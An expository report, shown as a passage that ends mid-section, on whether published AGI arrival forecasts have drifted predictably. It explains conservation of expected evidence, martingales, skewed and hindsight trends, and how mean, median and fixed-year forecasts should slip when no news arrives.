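# Whether AGI Forecasts Have Drifted Predictably, and How to Test It

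## What conservation of expected evidence asks of a forecaster

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is, roughly, AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. People have published forecasts of its arrival for decades. Some give a date by which the forecaster thinks AGI has an even chance of arriving, some give the probability that it arrives before a stated year, and others give a probability distribution over future years. Governments and companies plan around these forecasts, so it matters whether forecasters handle evidence well.

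The RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), drafted mostly by language models under human direction, describes a shift in AGI forecasts over about five years from mid-century towards the near term. According to the report, prediction markets and models built on trends in computing power now put their central estimates in the 2030s. Individual forecasters sometimes moved their dates later, but the general direction was earlier.

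Forecasters who moved their AGI dates from 2050 to 2045, then to 2040, then into the 2030s may have updated too slowly, when they could have made the whole move at once. Or excitement may have pushed everyone's dates too early, in which case they will drift back. Or each step may have been a sound response to news that nobody had when they made the previous forecast. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored forecasts against 18 months of progress and concluded that most groups had expected too little, which counts against the excitement explanation but is compatible with the other two. Telling the explanations apart requires knowing what a rational series of forecasts looks like, and the requirement for rationality is weaker than many people assume.

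### The rule and its derivation

A forecaster's current probability must equal the average of the probabilities they might hold later, weighted by how likely each is. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes on AI risk and rationality, named this rule conservation of expected evidence in an August 2007 essay. The mathematics is much older. *Conservation of Expected Evidence*, a reference page on LessWrong, the forum that hosts the essay, gives two of its textbook names, the law of total expectation and the law of iterated expectations.

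The derivation is short. Let H be a hypothesis and E a piece of evidence that may or may not turn up. If H is true, it is true either together with E or without E, so

P(H) = P(H and E) + P(H and not E).

The definition of conditional probability turns each term on the right into a product:

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E).

Here P(H | E) means the probability of H given E. A forecaster who updates by Bayes' rule will assign H that probability if she observes E, and P(H | not E) if she doesn't. So the right-hand side is the average of her possible future probabilities, and the left-hand side is her current probability.

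Suppose a forecaster gives 30% to the hypothesis that AGI arrives by 2035. Next year she will learn whether AI systems pass a demanding test. She thinks a pass is 80% likely if the hypothesis is true and 30% likely if it is false. Her overall probability of a pass is therefore 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.3, or 45%.

| Result | Chance of seeing it | Probability afterwards | Revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | 45% | 53.3% | up 23.3 points |
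| Fail | 55% | 10.9% | down 19.1 points |

The 53.3% is 0.24, the chance that the hypothesis is true and the test is passed, divided by 0.45, the chance of a pass. The 10.9% is 0.06, the chance that the hypothesis is true and the test is failed, divided by 0.55, the chance of a fail. The average of the two results, weighted by the chances of a pass and a fail, is 30%, where she began, so the revisions cancel when weighted the same way.

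Suppose the test comes back as a pass and her probability rises to 53.3%. She was still right not to hold 53.3% a year earlier, because she did not yet have that evidence and a fail was more likely. The rule does forbid expecting a pass to raise her probability while denying that a fail would lower it.

A revision is the change from one forecast to the next on the same question. A series of forecasts is a martingale if the expected revision is zero at every step, given everything known at that step. The usual example is a gambler's fortune in a fair game. The property holds over any number of steps, so a forecaster who gives 30% today also expects to give 30%, on average, in two years or in ten. Her probability goes to 0% or 100% when the question closes, so today's 30% is also her chance of finishing at 100%.

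Economists apply the same idea to markets. In *Proof that Properly Anticipated Prices Fluctuate Randomly* (2015, reprinted from 1965), Samuelson deduced from a general model of prices that the next change in a price is uncorrelated with earlier changes. If traders could see a rise coming, they would buy now and push the price up immediately. Samuelson then extended the result to prices that rise by a constant average percentage per unit of time. Investors may need that gain as payment for holding an asset, but nobody needs payment for holding a belief, so a probability should have no expected drift.

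### Whose expectations, and how good they are

Philosophers reached the rule by another road. Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984 a principle called Reflection, under which a person treats her future self as an expert. Write Cr₀ for her degrees of belief now and Cr₁ for her degrees of belief later. Then

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r.

Supposing that she will later believe A to degree r, a forecaster should believe A to degree r. Averaging over every r she thinks possible gives the forecaster's rule that her present degree of belief should equal the one she expects to have later.

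The standard defence of Reflection is a betting argument. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2035 a 30% chance today and is certain to give it 40% next month. Today she considers 30 cents a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if AGI arrives by 2035, so she is willing to sell one. Next month she will consider 40 cents fair and be willing to buy it back. After both trades she has lost ten cents, whether or not AGI arrives by 2035.

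*Distorted Reflection* (Briggs, 2009) collects good counterexamples to this rule, though the betting argument for it looks decisive. In one, from David Christensen, you know that you are about to take a drug that will make you 99% sure you can fly by flapping your arms. You plainly should not be 99% sure now. In another, from Patrick Maher, you are 90% sure that a magician friend knows how a coin landed, and you know that he can talk you into certainty that he does. That is no reason to be certain already. Briggs therefore qualifies the rule so that a person's belief must match her expected future belief only if she is certain that she will update properly and on true evidence. On this account, the betting argument shows that someone who breaks the unqualified rule doubts herself, which is a lesser defect than incoherence.

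This exception matters for AGI. A forecaster may know that she overreacts to impressive product launches, and so predict that her estimate will rise next spring. She would be wrong to raise it today for that reason, because the expected rise is a mistake and her present forecast may be fine. She also doesn't need to be infallible to follow the rule; the concern is errors that she can expect to lean in one direction. Briggs discusses Rational Joe, a character invented by Mitchell Green and Christopher Hitchcock. Joe sometimes misjudges how strongly his evidence supports a claim, but he still satisfies Reflection because he expects his overestimates to balance his underestimates.

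I-told-you-so arguments tend to overlook a second limit of the rule. It concerns the forecaster's own expectations, which can be badly wrong. Suppose that, on the evidence available, the 30% forecaster should have started at 60%. The probability of a pass on the test is then 60%, not the 45% she expects. If she updates flawlessly from her own starting point, her average new probability is 0.6 × 53.3% + 0.4 × 10.9%, or about 36.4%. An outsider who knew the right starting point would have predicted this rise of more than six points, while the forecaster would not have, even though her reasoning was consistent.

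A test of real forecasts therefore checks both the updating and the starting point. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) derives such tests, and for this reason it works mainly with a Bayesian whose initial probability matches the objective chance. For elections or ball games, researchers can look at many cases to see whether the starting points were reasonable. AGI has only one history, so if its forecasts turn out to have drifted predictably, the drift alone will not show whether people started with the wrong probabilities or updated too slowly.

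This report uses "predictable drift" to mean revisions whose average direction someone could have forecast from information available beforehand. To call the forecasters irrational, we would also need to show that this information was available to them. An engineer who has seen an unreleased model may be able to predict which way the public's forecasts will move when it comes out, but that doesn't make the public irrational, because the engineer has information the public lacks.

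### Probabilities, means and medians

The rule applies directly to the probability that AGI arrives by a given year, such as 2035. The year has to stay fixed because "within ten years" refers to a different event each time someone asks, so a change in the answer is not a revision of one forecast.

The rule also applies to a mean date, the average of all possible arrival dates weighted by probability, but almost nobody publishes one. A forecaster who gives any chance to AGI never arriving has no finite mean date. Forecasters instead publish the median date, by which they give AGI a 50% chance of arriving, and the rule does not apply to medians.

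A rational forecaster can expect her median to move in a particular direction. Suppose she gives AGI a 40% chance of arriving in 2030, 20% in 2040 and 40% in 2100. Her median is 2040 and her mean is 2060. Tomorrow an oracle will tell her the true year, and her median will move to it. Weighted by her probabilities, the three possible new medians average 2060, so she expects her median to move 20 years later on average.

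Real forecasts have roughly this shape. On Metaculus, a public forecasting platform, an undated copy of the question list gives a median of 3 September 2027 for the first "weakly general" AI system, with a range from 23 September 2026 to 1 November 2029. The range extends about eleven months before the median and twenty-six months after it. A long late tail usually puts the mean after the median, so this effect would tend to push the expected median later, which makes it a poor explanation for a run of moves towards earlier dates. Still, a trend in median dates is not enough on its own to show a violation of conservation of expected evidence.

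### Three claims that people run together

The rule supports only the claim that the expected revision to a probability or mean is zero, subject to the qualifications above about trusting one's future self.

Conservation of expected evidence does not require a rise and a fall to be equally likely, though people often infer that it does. In the 30% example, the forecast has a 45% chance of rising and a 55% chance of falling, but the expected change is zero because the rise would be larger than the fall. Other questions can be far more lopsided, so that a rational forecaster expects many small moves in one direction, with a slim chance of a big move in the other.

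A rational forecast can show a trend in hindsight. The third claim, that it should not, causes most of the confusion in arguments about AGI, because people look back at past forecasts on charts. Augenblick and Rabin give the example of two fair coins tossed one after the other. The chance of two heads starts at 25%, rises to 50% if the first coin lands heads, and reaches 100% if the second does too. This happens one time in four, and anyone shown only that series afterwards would see a trend, even though the observer did not update too slowly. Half the time, the first coin lands tails and the chance drops to zero at once. In the remaining quarter of cases, it rises to 50% and then falls to zero. Averaged over all the possible series, the chance stays at 25% throughout.

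Augenblick and Rabin also prove a stronger result about forecasts of quantities. For any series of expected values, however jagged or steadily sloping, some pattern of incoming news would lead a rational forecaster to produce that series with probability arbitrarily close to 1. This is possible because an expected value has no built-in scale. Repeated swings between 0.01 and 0.99 are very strange if the only possible outcomes are 0 and 1, but unremarkable if the outcomes run from minus 1,000 to 1,000. A single chart of someone's mean AGI date therefore cannot show that the person was irrational without further assumptions about the news. A chart of median dates is if anything less informative, since the rule does not apply to medians.

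Probabilities are easier to test because they are bounded between 0 and 1. A rational forecaster at 5% will reach 100% at most one time in twenty. Even so, the persuasive evidence would be a pattern that someone could have specified in advance and used to predict the direction of the next revision repeatedly, across many forecasters or questions.

### What there is to test

There are three sources of data on AGI forecasts. Platforms such as Metaculus let people change their forecasts at any time, so they record changes in the crowd's forecast almost continuously. Surveys ask hundreds or thousands of AI researchers at intervals of a year or more, and their median forecasts have moved earlier. Individual forecasters also publish their own revisions, often with reasons. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote on 10 November that they all now expected a "superhuman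 AI researcher" in 2027, barring a deliberate slowdown. The most bullish of them had previously given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

The rule applies to a single forecaster who gathers information over time, and most of these series don't track a single forecaster. A panel survey asks the same people again, so it records real revisions. A repeated cross-section asks a fresh sample the same questions each time. Suppose half of this year's sample says 20% and half says 40%, for an average of 30%. If three-quarters of next year's sample happens to say 40% and the rest 20%, the average rises to 35%, even though nobody has changed their mind. Forecasting platforms have a similar problem because forecasters join and leave.

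Definitions also differ. The Metaculus list puts a "weakly general" system in September 2027 and the first "general" one in November 2030. In the expert survey that Sarma and colleagues cite, the median was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Splicing two such series together would produce an apparent revision of decades even if no forecast had changed.

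The worst limitation is that no AGI question has closed with an arrival that people agree on. Some do claim that AGI has arrived. In *AGI Has Arrived, But It's Just Barely Competent*, the research and advisory firm Forrester announces that OpenAI's model Astra meets a definition the firm had published thirteen months earlier, and it calls this the first of four stages. That settles the matter only under Forrester's definition. Sarma and colleagues list the lack of resolved forecasts among the field's main weaknesses, because without them nobody can check whether events given a 30% probability happened about 30% of the time. For AGI itself, then, one can ask whether the revisions were foreseeable, but nobody can yet measure whether they brought the forecasts closer to the truth.

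## Why a rational forecast can move mostly in one direction

In March 2022 the blogger Scott Alexander noted that the Metaculus forecast of the chance that Kyiv would fall to Russian forces by April had gone from 69% to 14% in two weeks, dropping almost every day. He found this odd because, as he wrote in *Mantic Monday 3/14/22* (2022), if a share price fell for twenty days running, someone would start betting on a further fall, and that would end the run. Polymarket, a betting market, showed much the same pattern on a related question, so out-of-date forecasts holding up the Metaculus average may not fully explain the steady decline. He suggested, among other explanations, that forecasters change their minds too slowly.

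Two months later Eliezer Yudkowsky made a similar complaint about AGI. The Metaculus crowd had just moved its date for a weak form of AGI much earlier, after DeepMind announced Gato, a single system that could play games and handle language. Yudkowsky posted that a slightly better Bayesian spends a lifetime watching others "slowly update in excruciatingly predictable directions", while the Bayesian's own beliefs follow "a random epistemic walk".

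This was a jibe, and Yudkowsky didn't set out an argument. The reasoning behind it seems to be:

1. A rational forecaster's present probability already takes account of everything she expects to learn.
2. So nobody with the same information can say whether her next revision will probably be up or down.
3. So her past forecasts should wander, with rises and falls about equally common.
4. The crowd's AGI forecasts have moved in one direction again and again.
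5. So the crowd is updating badly.

Gregory Lewis (2023) accepts the first premise, conservation of expected evidence, but rejects the second in *Rational predictions often update predictably*, an essay he first posted in 2022. Conservation of expected evidence fixes only the mean of a forecaster's later probabilities, so a small rise can be likely as long as the rarer fall would be large. Without the second premise, the third has no support, and the crowd's one-way record does not prove anything about its reasoning.

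Yudkowsky was right if a "random epistemic walk" means only that the average next step is zero, because a rational forecaster's beliefs do follow such a walk. But under that definition a long run in one direction is quite possible, and "predictable directions" are no longer a sign of error.

### A falling price that is always right

A commenter on *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?*, which was a reply to Alexander, gave the clearest example. Someone rolls a ten-sided die once a day, and people bet on whether a 0 will come up within ten days. If no 0 has come up and n rolls are left, the chance is 1 − 0.9ⁿ. It starts at about 65% and falls with each roll that isn't a 0, reaching zero after the tenth.

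| Rolls so far, none a 0 | Chance of a 0 within the ten days | Next roll is not a 0 (90% likely) | Next roll is a 0 (10% likely) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 65.1% | down 3.9 points | up 34.9 points |
| 3 | 52.2% | down 5.3 points | up 47.8 points |
| 6 | 34.4% | down 7.3 points | up 65.6 points |
| 9 | 10.0% | down 10.0 points | up 90.0 points |

In every row, the rise is nine times the size of the fall and one-ninth as likely, so the expected change is zero. No 0 will come up in about 35% of these markets, and their charts will show ten consecutive falls.

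This also answers Alexander's question about why nobody bets against the trend. A trader who sells at 65.1 cents on the first day and buys back after the next roll gains 3.9 cents nine times in ten and loses 34.9 cents the other time, so on average she makes nothing. Someone who forecasts 0% from the start will be wrong in 65% of markets. Alexander added a similar correction to his post, from a reader who compared the Kyiv forecast to waiting for a radioactive atom to decay.

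A forecaster can even be certain that her probability will rise for a while. Pruss (2023) discusses a cable technician who is equally likely to come in the morning, which starts at 8:00, or in the afternoon. Unless he arrives at exactly 8:00, there will be a time just afterwards when part of the morning has passed without him, so the chance of an afternoon visit will be above 50%. Suppose the morning ends at noon and a morning visit is equally likely to happen at any moment in it. There is an 87.5% chance that he won't have come by 9:00, which would raise the probability of an afternoon visit to 57.1%, and a 12.5% chance that he will have, which would reduce it to zero. The weighted average is still 50%.

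The approaching deadline explains less than half of the Kyiv decline. If the city had the same chance of falling on each day until 1 April, two uneventful weeks would have taken the forecast from 69% to about 48%, but it fell to 14%. The obvious candidates for the rest of the drop are news of how badly the Russian advance was going and forecasters' slowness in absorbing that news. The die example doesn't show how much each contributed.

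It helps even less with AGI forecasts. Other things being equal, each year without AGI should lower the chance that it arrives by 2035, but forecasts after 2020 mostly moved towards earlier arrival.

A second comment on the Metaculus post gives an example that runs upwards. A company's shares trade at $100 when a buyer offers $200 for each. The price jumps to about $170, which implies a 70% chance that the deal goes through if one ignores interest and any payment for risk. It then rises slowly towards $200, unless the deal collapses and it drops back to about $100. An AGI forecaster could be in the same position. Suppose she puts the probability of AGI by some year at 60%, and thinks there is a 90% chance that progress will continue for another year and raise that probability by two points. To be consistent, she must also think that a stall would lower it by 18 points. Her forecast would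 then move earlier in most years without her making any mistake.

### Checking the election example

Lewis thinks this kind of skew is common even without a deadline effect. His example is the 2022 French presidential election. In January of that year, Metaculus gave Emmanuel Macron about a 60% chance of winning. Lewis argues that a forecaster who thinks Macron is the favourite should expect the next piece of news to favour him too. If it does, her forecast rises from 60% to 63%, because she expected the good news but wasn't certain of it. If it doesn't, she is more surprised, and her forecast falls to 54%.

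Lewis doesn't say how likely the good news is, and his numbers obey the rule for only one value. A gain of 3 points with probability p has to cancel a loss of 6 points with probability 1 − p:

3p = 6(1 − p), so p = 2/3.

The chance of good news is different from Macron's 60% chance of winning. Using 60% for both would give an expected fall of 0.6 points, which would break the rule.

The example works with p at two-thirds, but only for a particular kind of news. By Bayes' rule, good news has to be 70% likely if Macron is going to win and about 62% likely if he is going to lose. Good news is therefore common either way and is weak evidence, while bad news is rarer and is stronger evidence. A 60% forecast doesn't imply that the news will follow this pattern. If good news instead pointed to victory exactly as strongly as bad news pointed to defeat, good news that lifted the forecast to 63% would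 have only a 50.6% chance of arriving, and bad news would lower the forecast to 56.9%.

So Lewis overstates his case when he argues that each small step has a "similar expected bias" because the forecast is more likely to end at 100% than at 0%. The skew in a single small step depends on the kind of news. *Mathematical Politics* (2025) works out the limiting case, in which information arrives continuously, mixed with noise. The forecast then has no drift, and its movements are proportional to pure random noise, so over a very short interval it is as likely to rise as to fall. A favourite's tendency to rise appears only over longer periods.

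Lewis is right that a rational forecast can move in the same direction many times in a row, but how surprising such a run is depends heavily on what the forecaster was waiting for. If twenty independent news items are all like those in Lewis's example, the chance that all twenty favour Macron is about 1 in 2,000. If good and bad news are equally informative, it is about 1 in 500,000. But if the forecaster is waiting for a sudden event with a 1% chance each day, the chance of twenty moves in a row in the same direction is 82%.

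### Foresight and hindsight

Sound forecasts also show trends in hindsight, as the two coins did, and for AGI this probably matters more than skew.

*Posterior Probabilities* (2020), a mathematical note, describes the situation with two characters, Alice and Carroll. Alice doesn't know which state of the world is the true one, and she expects no change on average in the probability she gives to any state. Carroll knows the true state, and thinks it more likely than Alice does that she will end up giving it a high probability. In *Bayesian Inference Does Not Lead You Astray... On Average*, Francetich and Kreps (2014) prove that a Bayesian's probability for the true state never falls on average, where the average is taken over the evidence that state produces.

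The forecaster from the previous section can take Alice's role. She gives a 30% chance to AGI by 2035, and she now sees one test a year for three years. Each test has an 80% chance of being passed if AGI will arrive by 2035 and a 30% chance if it won't. The results are independent of one another, given whether AGI will arrive by then.

| Tests seen | Average forecast if AGI arrives by 2035 | Average forecast if it doesn't | Average over both, at her own 30% and 70% |
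|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 1 | 45% | 24% | 30% |
| 2 | 56% | 19% | 30% |
| 3 | 64% | 15% | 30% |

If AGI is coming early, she revises upwards almost steadily, and a chart of her forecasts looks like that of someone who reacts too slowly, even though she makes full use of each result as it arrives. She couldn't have raised her forecast sooner without already knowing that AGI was coming early. Her actual path will be bumpier than the average, but if AGI will arrive by 2035, she still has a 51% chance of seeing three passes in a row.

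Someone who says "you should have seen this coming" is usually relying on the second column. The complaint is fair only if the evidence available at the time should have led the forecaster to start well above 30%, which the chart can't show.

Economists have found the same problem in forecasts with much longer records. Errors in professional interest-rate forecasts tend to fall in one direction, and earlier revisions help predict them, which looks irrational. Farmer, Nakamura and Steinsson (2024), in *Learning about the Long Run*, show that Bayesian forecasters would produce these patterns if they had to learn how the economy works from data that reveal it slowly. They find the same for the Congressional Budget Office's forecasts of economic growth. In a 2022 presentation of the work, Farmer and colleagues cite the economist Cieslak's point that a statistician who finds the pattern afterwards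 is using a relationship that was much harder to detect at the time. AGI forecasters are also still learning how the process they are forecasting works, with far less data.

### One-way movement as weak evidence

These arguments don't show that the Metaculus forecasters updated rationally. One commenter on Lewis's essay agreed that rational beliefs needn't look like a random walk, but argued that one-way movement is still evidence of sluggish updating. Sound forecasters sometimes move in one direction for a long time, but if sluggish forecasters do so more often, then by Bayes' rule, seeing this pattern should raise the probability that the Metaculus forecasters are sluggish.

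The commenter guessed that the pattern on Metaculus was about twice as likely under sluggish updating as under correct updating, and said openly that the figure was made up. Taking it at face value, the calculation is

odds afterwards = odds before × 2.

Someone who began at 50%, or odds of 1 to 1, ends at odds of 2 to 1, or about 67%. Someone who began at 20% ends at about 33%. Getting from 50% to 95% would take a likelihood ratio of 19 to 1.

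This approach seems right, and most of the disagreement should then be about the ratio. In the die market it is close to 1, since a perfect forecaster's price also falls nearly every day. It may be higher for AGI, because forecasts moved earlier even though time passing without AGI should, by itself, move them later. But if AI has advanced faster than the evidence gave people reason to expect, sound forecasters would have moved earlier too, which would bring the ratio closer to 1. Two independent series, each with a ratio of 2, would raise a probability of 50% to 80%, but the AGI platforms and surveys that show the trend all respond to the same news, so their ratios cannot be multiplied this way.

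The commenter also thought that sluggishness was already common, partly because they had found it hard to avoid themselves. The main post in *Is Metaculus Slow to Update?* gives that view little support. It compares each day's change with the next across about 1,000 yes-or-no questions, and finds that a rise was usually followed by a slight fall. Only the questions with the most forecasts showed some momentum, with a correlation of perhaps 0.1 that had gone by the second day. These results are reassuring about daily movements, but they are very little evidence on whether a crowd can be years late on a question that takes decades to settle.

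### Watching the crowd come your way

Yudkowsky's post also implied that the crowd was moving towards an opinion he already held. A few days later, the pseudonymous forecaster Jotto999 (2022) argued in *Beware boasting about non-existent forecasting track records* that seeing a crowd move towards your opinion is not a track record. A track record needs forecasts written down beforehand, wording clear enough for people to agree on what happened, numerical probabilities, and enough cases to rule out luck. Yudkowsky had said that his behaviour seemed to reveal a median date "well before 2050", but he considered naming particular years harmful and hadn't put a distribution on Metaculus. Jotto999 compared him to a market pundit who always predicts trouble and takes the credit after every fall.

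Lewis uses a calculation to show why this matters. Suppose the crowd says 90% on each of ten questions and is well calibrated, so nine of the events happen and one doesn't. An overconfident forecaster says 99% on all ten. As evidence comes in, the crowd moves towards her on nine of the questions, and she seems to have been ahead of it each time. Yet she has the worse Brier score, which adds up the squared gaps between forecasts and outcomes, so lower is better. Her average is 0.196 per question and the crowd's is 0.180. Each success lowers her total by about 0.02 relative to the crowd's, and the single failure raises it by 0.34. If only three of the questions have closed, there is a 70% chance that the failure isn't among them and she has been right every time.

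With AGI there is only one question, and there is no general agreement that it has been resolved. Someone who was simply too confident about early AGI and someone who read the evidence better than everyone else would both have seen other people's forecasts move towards their own.

Several people defended Yudkowsky, at least partly. Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, told Jotto999 that it was unfair to write that Yudkowsky had "claimed" a great track record, because claiming better judgement about AGI is not the same as claiming a great track record. Jotto999 changed the word to "implied". Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, was less sympathetic. Yudkowsky had said that events had turned out closer to his view than to the economist Robin Hanson's in their old debate about how suddenly AI would take off. Christiano agreed on some points, but thought that the growth of AI into billion-dollar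 projects counted against Yudkowsky's view that a small group could get far ahead of the rest of the world. He saw little use in rescoring old debates unless people also made new predictions.

Kokotajlo thought that Metaculus should have moved before Gato came out, because Gato only combined components that researchers had already published. But the question required a single system that could do both language tasks and game playing. David Johnston, one of the forecasters on the question, explained that he had doubted anyone would bother to build one until long after it was possible. Gato removed that doubt, and he moved his date from 2034 to 2026. If he was right to have the doubt, Gato was new evidence on the question as Metaculus had worded it, even for someone who already knew that the technology was ready.

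## How an AGI date should move when no news arrives

Gato led David Johnston to move his AGI date eight years earlier in one step. Most months bring no news like that, but a forecaster still learns that AGI didn't arrive. She has to rule out this month, which leaves only later dates in her distribution. So a rational forecaster's date should usually slip later when nothing happens. These slips balance the small chance of a large move earlier, when AGI arrives or a breakthrough makes it look close.

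No-news drift is the change in a forecast that comes only from time passing without AGI arriving. Its speed depends on the shape of the forecaster's probability distribution. After the same year without news, one forecaster may have to move her date by seven weeks and another by two years.

### Two rules for a slipping date

The tools come from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that deals with how long things last. Ord (2023), in *The Lindy Effect*, gives the definitions needed here. Write S(t) for the probability that AGI hasn't arrived by time t, and f(t) for the probability density of its arriving at t. The hazard rate is

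λ(t) = f(t) / S(t),

which is the chance per unit of time that AGI arrives now, given that it hasn't arrived yet.

For the mean date M, the rule follows from conservation of expected evidence. Over a short time dt, AGI arrives with probability λ(t)dt, and the mean then falls from M to t. Otherwise the mean rises by a small amount dM. The rise and the fall have to cancel on average, so

dM/dt = λ(t) × (M − t).

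The mean date therefore moves later at a rate equal to the current hazard times the expected remaining wait. If a forecaster expects to wait 20 years and puts the current hazard at 3% a year, her mean date should move later by 0.6 years per year.

The median date m needs its own derivation. It is the date at which half of the remaining probability lies on each side, so S(m) = S(t)/2. Over a short time dt, the forecaster loses f(t)dt of probability from the front of her distribution. To keep the halves equal, the median has to move past half that much:

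f(m)dm = f(t)dt / 2.

Since f is the hazard times S, and S(m) is half of S(t), the S terms cancel and leave

dm/dt = λ(t) / λ(m).

The median date moves later at a rate equal to the current hazard divided by the hazard at the median date. Both rules assume that the forecaster started with a fixed distribution and has since learned only that AGI hasn't arrived.

| Shape of the distribution | Rate at which the mean date slips now, per year | Rate at which the median date slips now, per year |
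|---|---|---|
| Constant hazard | 1 year | 1 year |
| Uniform up to a last possible date | 0.5 years | 0.5 years |
| Hazard rising from 1% a year now to 10% a year at the median | 0.14 years | 0.1 years |
| Pareto with exponent 1 | no finite mean | 2 years |

With a constant hazard, the expected wait stays the same however long one has already waited, so the expected date moves one year later for every year that passes without AGI. With a uniform distribution, AGI is equally likely at any moment up to some final date. The mean and median are both halfway between now and that date, so they move half a year later each year.

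A rising hazard is probably closest to what most people with a date a decade or more away believe, since few of them think AGI is as likely this year as in their median year. The third row assumes a hazard that rises linearly, which puts the median about 12.6 years away. In the first year the median moves later by about seven weeks, because that year held very little of the probability. The median then slips faster. After ten years without news, the hazard is about 8% a year, and the median is four years later than it was at the start and slipping by more than seven months a year.

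### The Lindy effect

In the Pareto case, the expected remaining wait for AGI grows the longer people have already waited. This is a form of the Lindy effect, the tendency of things that have lasted longer to have longer left. People usually apply it to books or institutions, but here it applies to the period without AGI.

Ord points out that writers define the effect in incompatible ways. In one version, the median remaining life always equals the age so far. Survival then follows a Pareto distribution with exponent 1, so the chance of reaching n times the present age is 1/n. The period without AGI, counted from the 1956 Dartmouth College workshop that launched AI as a field, had lasted 70 years in 2026, which would put the median AGI date in 2096. Another year without AGI would make the age 71 and the median 2098.

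In the other version, the mean remaining life equals the age, which requires an exponent of 2. The mean date then moves two years later for every year that passes. *Technosignatures longevity and Lindy's law* (2024), which concerns signals from alien technology, allows the expected wait to be any fixed multiple *a* of the age, so the mean date moves 1 + *a* years later for every year that passes.

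A forecaster can be in the Pareto case without thinking that AGI is getting harder. Ord shows that a constant hazard is enough if she doesn't know how high it is. Suppose she considers every rate from zero up to some maximum K equally likely. Each quiet year counts against the high rates, which would probably have produced AGI already, so her estimate of the hazard falls even though the hazard itself hasn't changed. Averaged over all the rates, survival is

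S(t) = (1 − e^(−Kt)) / (Kt),

which approaches 1/(Kt) as t grows, and that is the Pareto curve with exponent 1.

*A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule* (Sevilla and Erdil, 2022) derives the same curve differently. After T years without an event, it puts the chance of another t years without it at 1/(1 + t/T). The paper starts from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace's rule that an event that has not happened in n trials has a 1/(n + 2) chance of happening in the next. The rule's answer depends on what counts as a trial, and nobody can say what does. After a decade without earthquakes, the chance of a second quiet decade is 2/3 if the whole decade counts as one trial and 11/21 if each year does. As Sevilla and Erdil divide the decade into shorter and shorter trials, the chance approaches 1/2.

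It is doubtful how far any of this applies to AGI. Ord finds that the effect survives, though the slip is smaller, if the true hazard grows as a power of time and only its scale is unknown. If the hazard grows in proportion to time, the median eventually slips by about 1.4 years per year. But the effect disappears if the hazard grows exponentially, which may be roughly what people believe if they think the chance of AGI follows the computing power used in AI. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* objects to the long tail of such forecasts. In 1993, when the journal *Nature* was 123 years old, a rule of this kind would have given it a one-in-ten chance of publishing for more than another 1,107 years. The same arithmetic, counted from 1956, gives a one-in-ten chance of no AGI before 2656. A forecaster who knows anything about the time scales should include that knowledge in her distribution,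 and most AGI forecasters think they do know something. The two-year slip is best treated as the result for a forecaster who knows almost nothing except the age.

### Mean, median or fixed-year probability

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 5% chance of arriving in any year, if it hasn't already arrived. Her mean date is the twentieth year from now. The mean moves one year later if AGI doesn't arrive this year, and 19 years earlier if it does. Since 0.95 × 1 equals 0.05 × 19, the expected change is zero, so her mean date is a martingale.

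A sound forecaster's AGI date is a martingale only if one counts the case in which AGI arrives. Every AGI forecast published so far was made before AGI had arrived, at least by general agreement, so a chart of past forecasts can't include the large drop in the date that would balance the moves later. If a sound forecaster's only news was AGI's absence, the chart would drift later throughout.

Besides, anyone who thinks AGI may never come has no finite mean date. *What do you mean by a two year AGI timeline* suggests that people who quote a single number are usually giving the median, and otherwise perhaps the mean over only those futures in which AGI arrives. That conditional mean is finite, but it isn't a martingale either.

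A commenter in *An inflection point for probability estimates* (2011), a LessWrong discussion, gave the example of someone in 2000 who thinks that AI is 90% likely to be possible and, if so, equally likely to arrive at any time up to 2100. Her belief that it is possible falls to 89% after 11 quiet years, about 82% after 50, and 47% after 90. Her mean arrival date, conditional on AI being possible, starts at 2050 and moves half a year later with each quiet year. Arrival would move it earlier, but the conditional mean is calculated as if AI were certain to be possible, which overstates the chance of arrival, so on average the date drifts later. Her median, which includes the chance of "never", starts in late 2055 and also moves half a year later with each quiet year. It reaches 2100 after about 89 quiet years, and after that she has no median date because "never" is more likely than not.

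Over the same 90 years, the chance that AI arrives in the following year rises from 0.9% to 4.7%. *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994) discusses this effect in everyday searches and waits, such as waiting for a bus that may not be running. Success on the next try can become more likely while success overall becomes less likely. A forecaster who has seen no news can therefore be right to think that AI is more likely than ever to arrive next year and also less likely to arrive at all.

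The median isn't a martingale either, as the oracle example showed. The forecaster with the 5% annual chance has a median about 13.5 years away. A quiet year moves it one year later and arrival moves it about 12.5 years earlier, for an average change of roughly +0.3 years. The average change is zero in the uniform case and a full year per year in the Pareto case. With the rising hazard from the table, a rational median drifts very slightly earlier on average. Anyone testing median dates for bias would need to know the shape of the distribution to work out how much drift to expect from an unbiased forecaster.

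A fixed-year probability p has neither defect. It exists even if AGI may never come, and it is always a martingale for a forecaster who trusts her own updating. While nothing happens, it falls at the rate

λ(t) × (1 − p),

which exactly offsets the chance λ(t) of a jump from p to 1. The 5% forecaster gives AGI a 40.1% chance of arriving within the next ten years. After one quiet year, with the deadline held fixed, she gives it 37.0%. So this series, too, falls in most quiet periods, as the price did in the die market. The difference is that its average change is known to be zero whatever the distribution looks like, which makes it the best of the three for testing. It does become uninformative when the year is so near or so far that the probability sits close to 0% or 100%. The other drawback is practical, since many people publish a median and nothing else.

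### An explicit rule for years of failure

*Semi-informative priors over AI timelines* (Davidson, 2021), written for the grant-making foundation Open Philanthropy, gives an explicit rule for updating a forecast on the failure to build AGI. Davidson defines AGI as programs that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as any human, at no greater cost. He imagines someone who went into isolation in 1956 and has since heard only how much research and computing went into AI each year, and that nobody has built AGI, and he asks what this person should believe.

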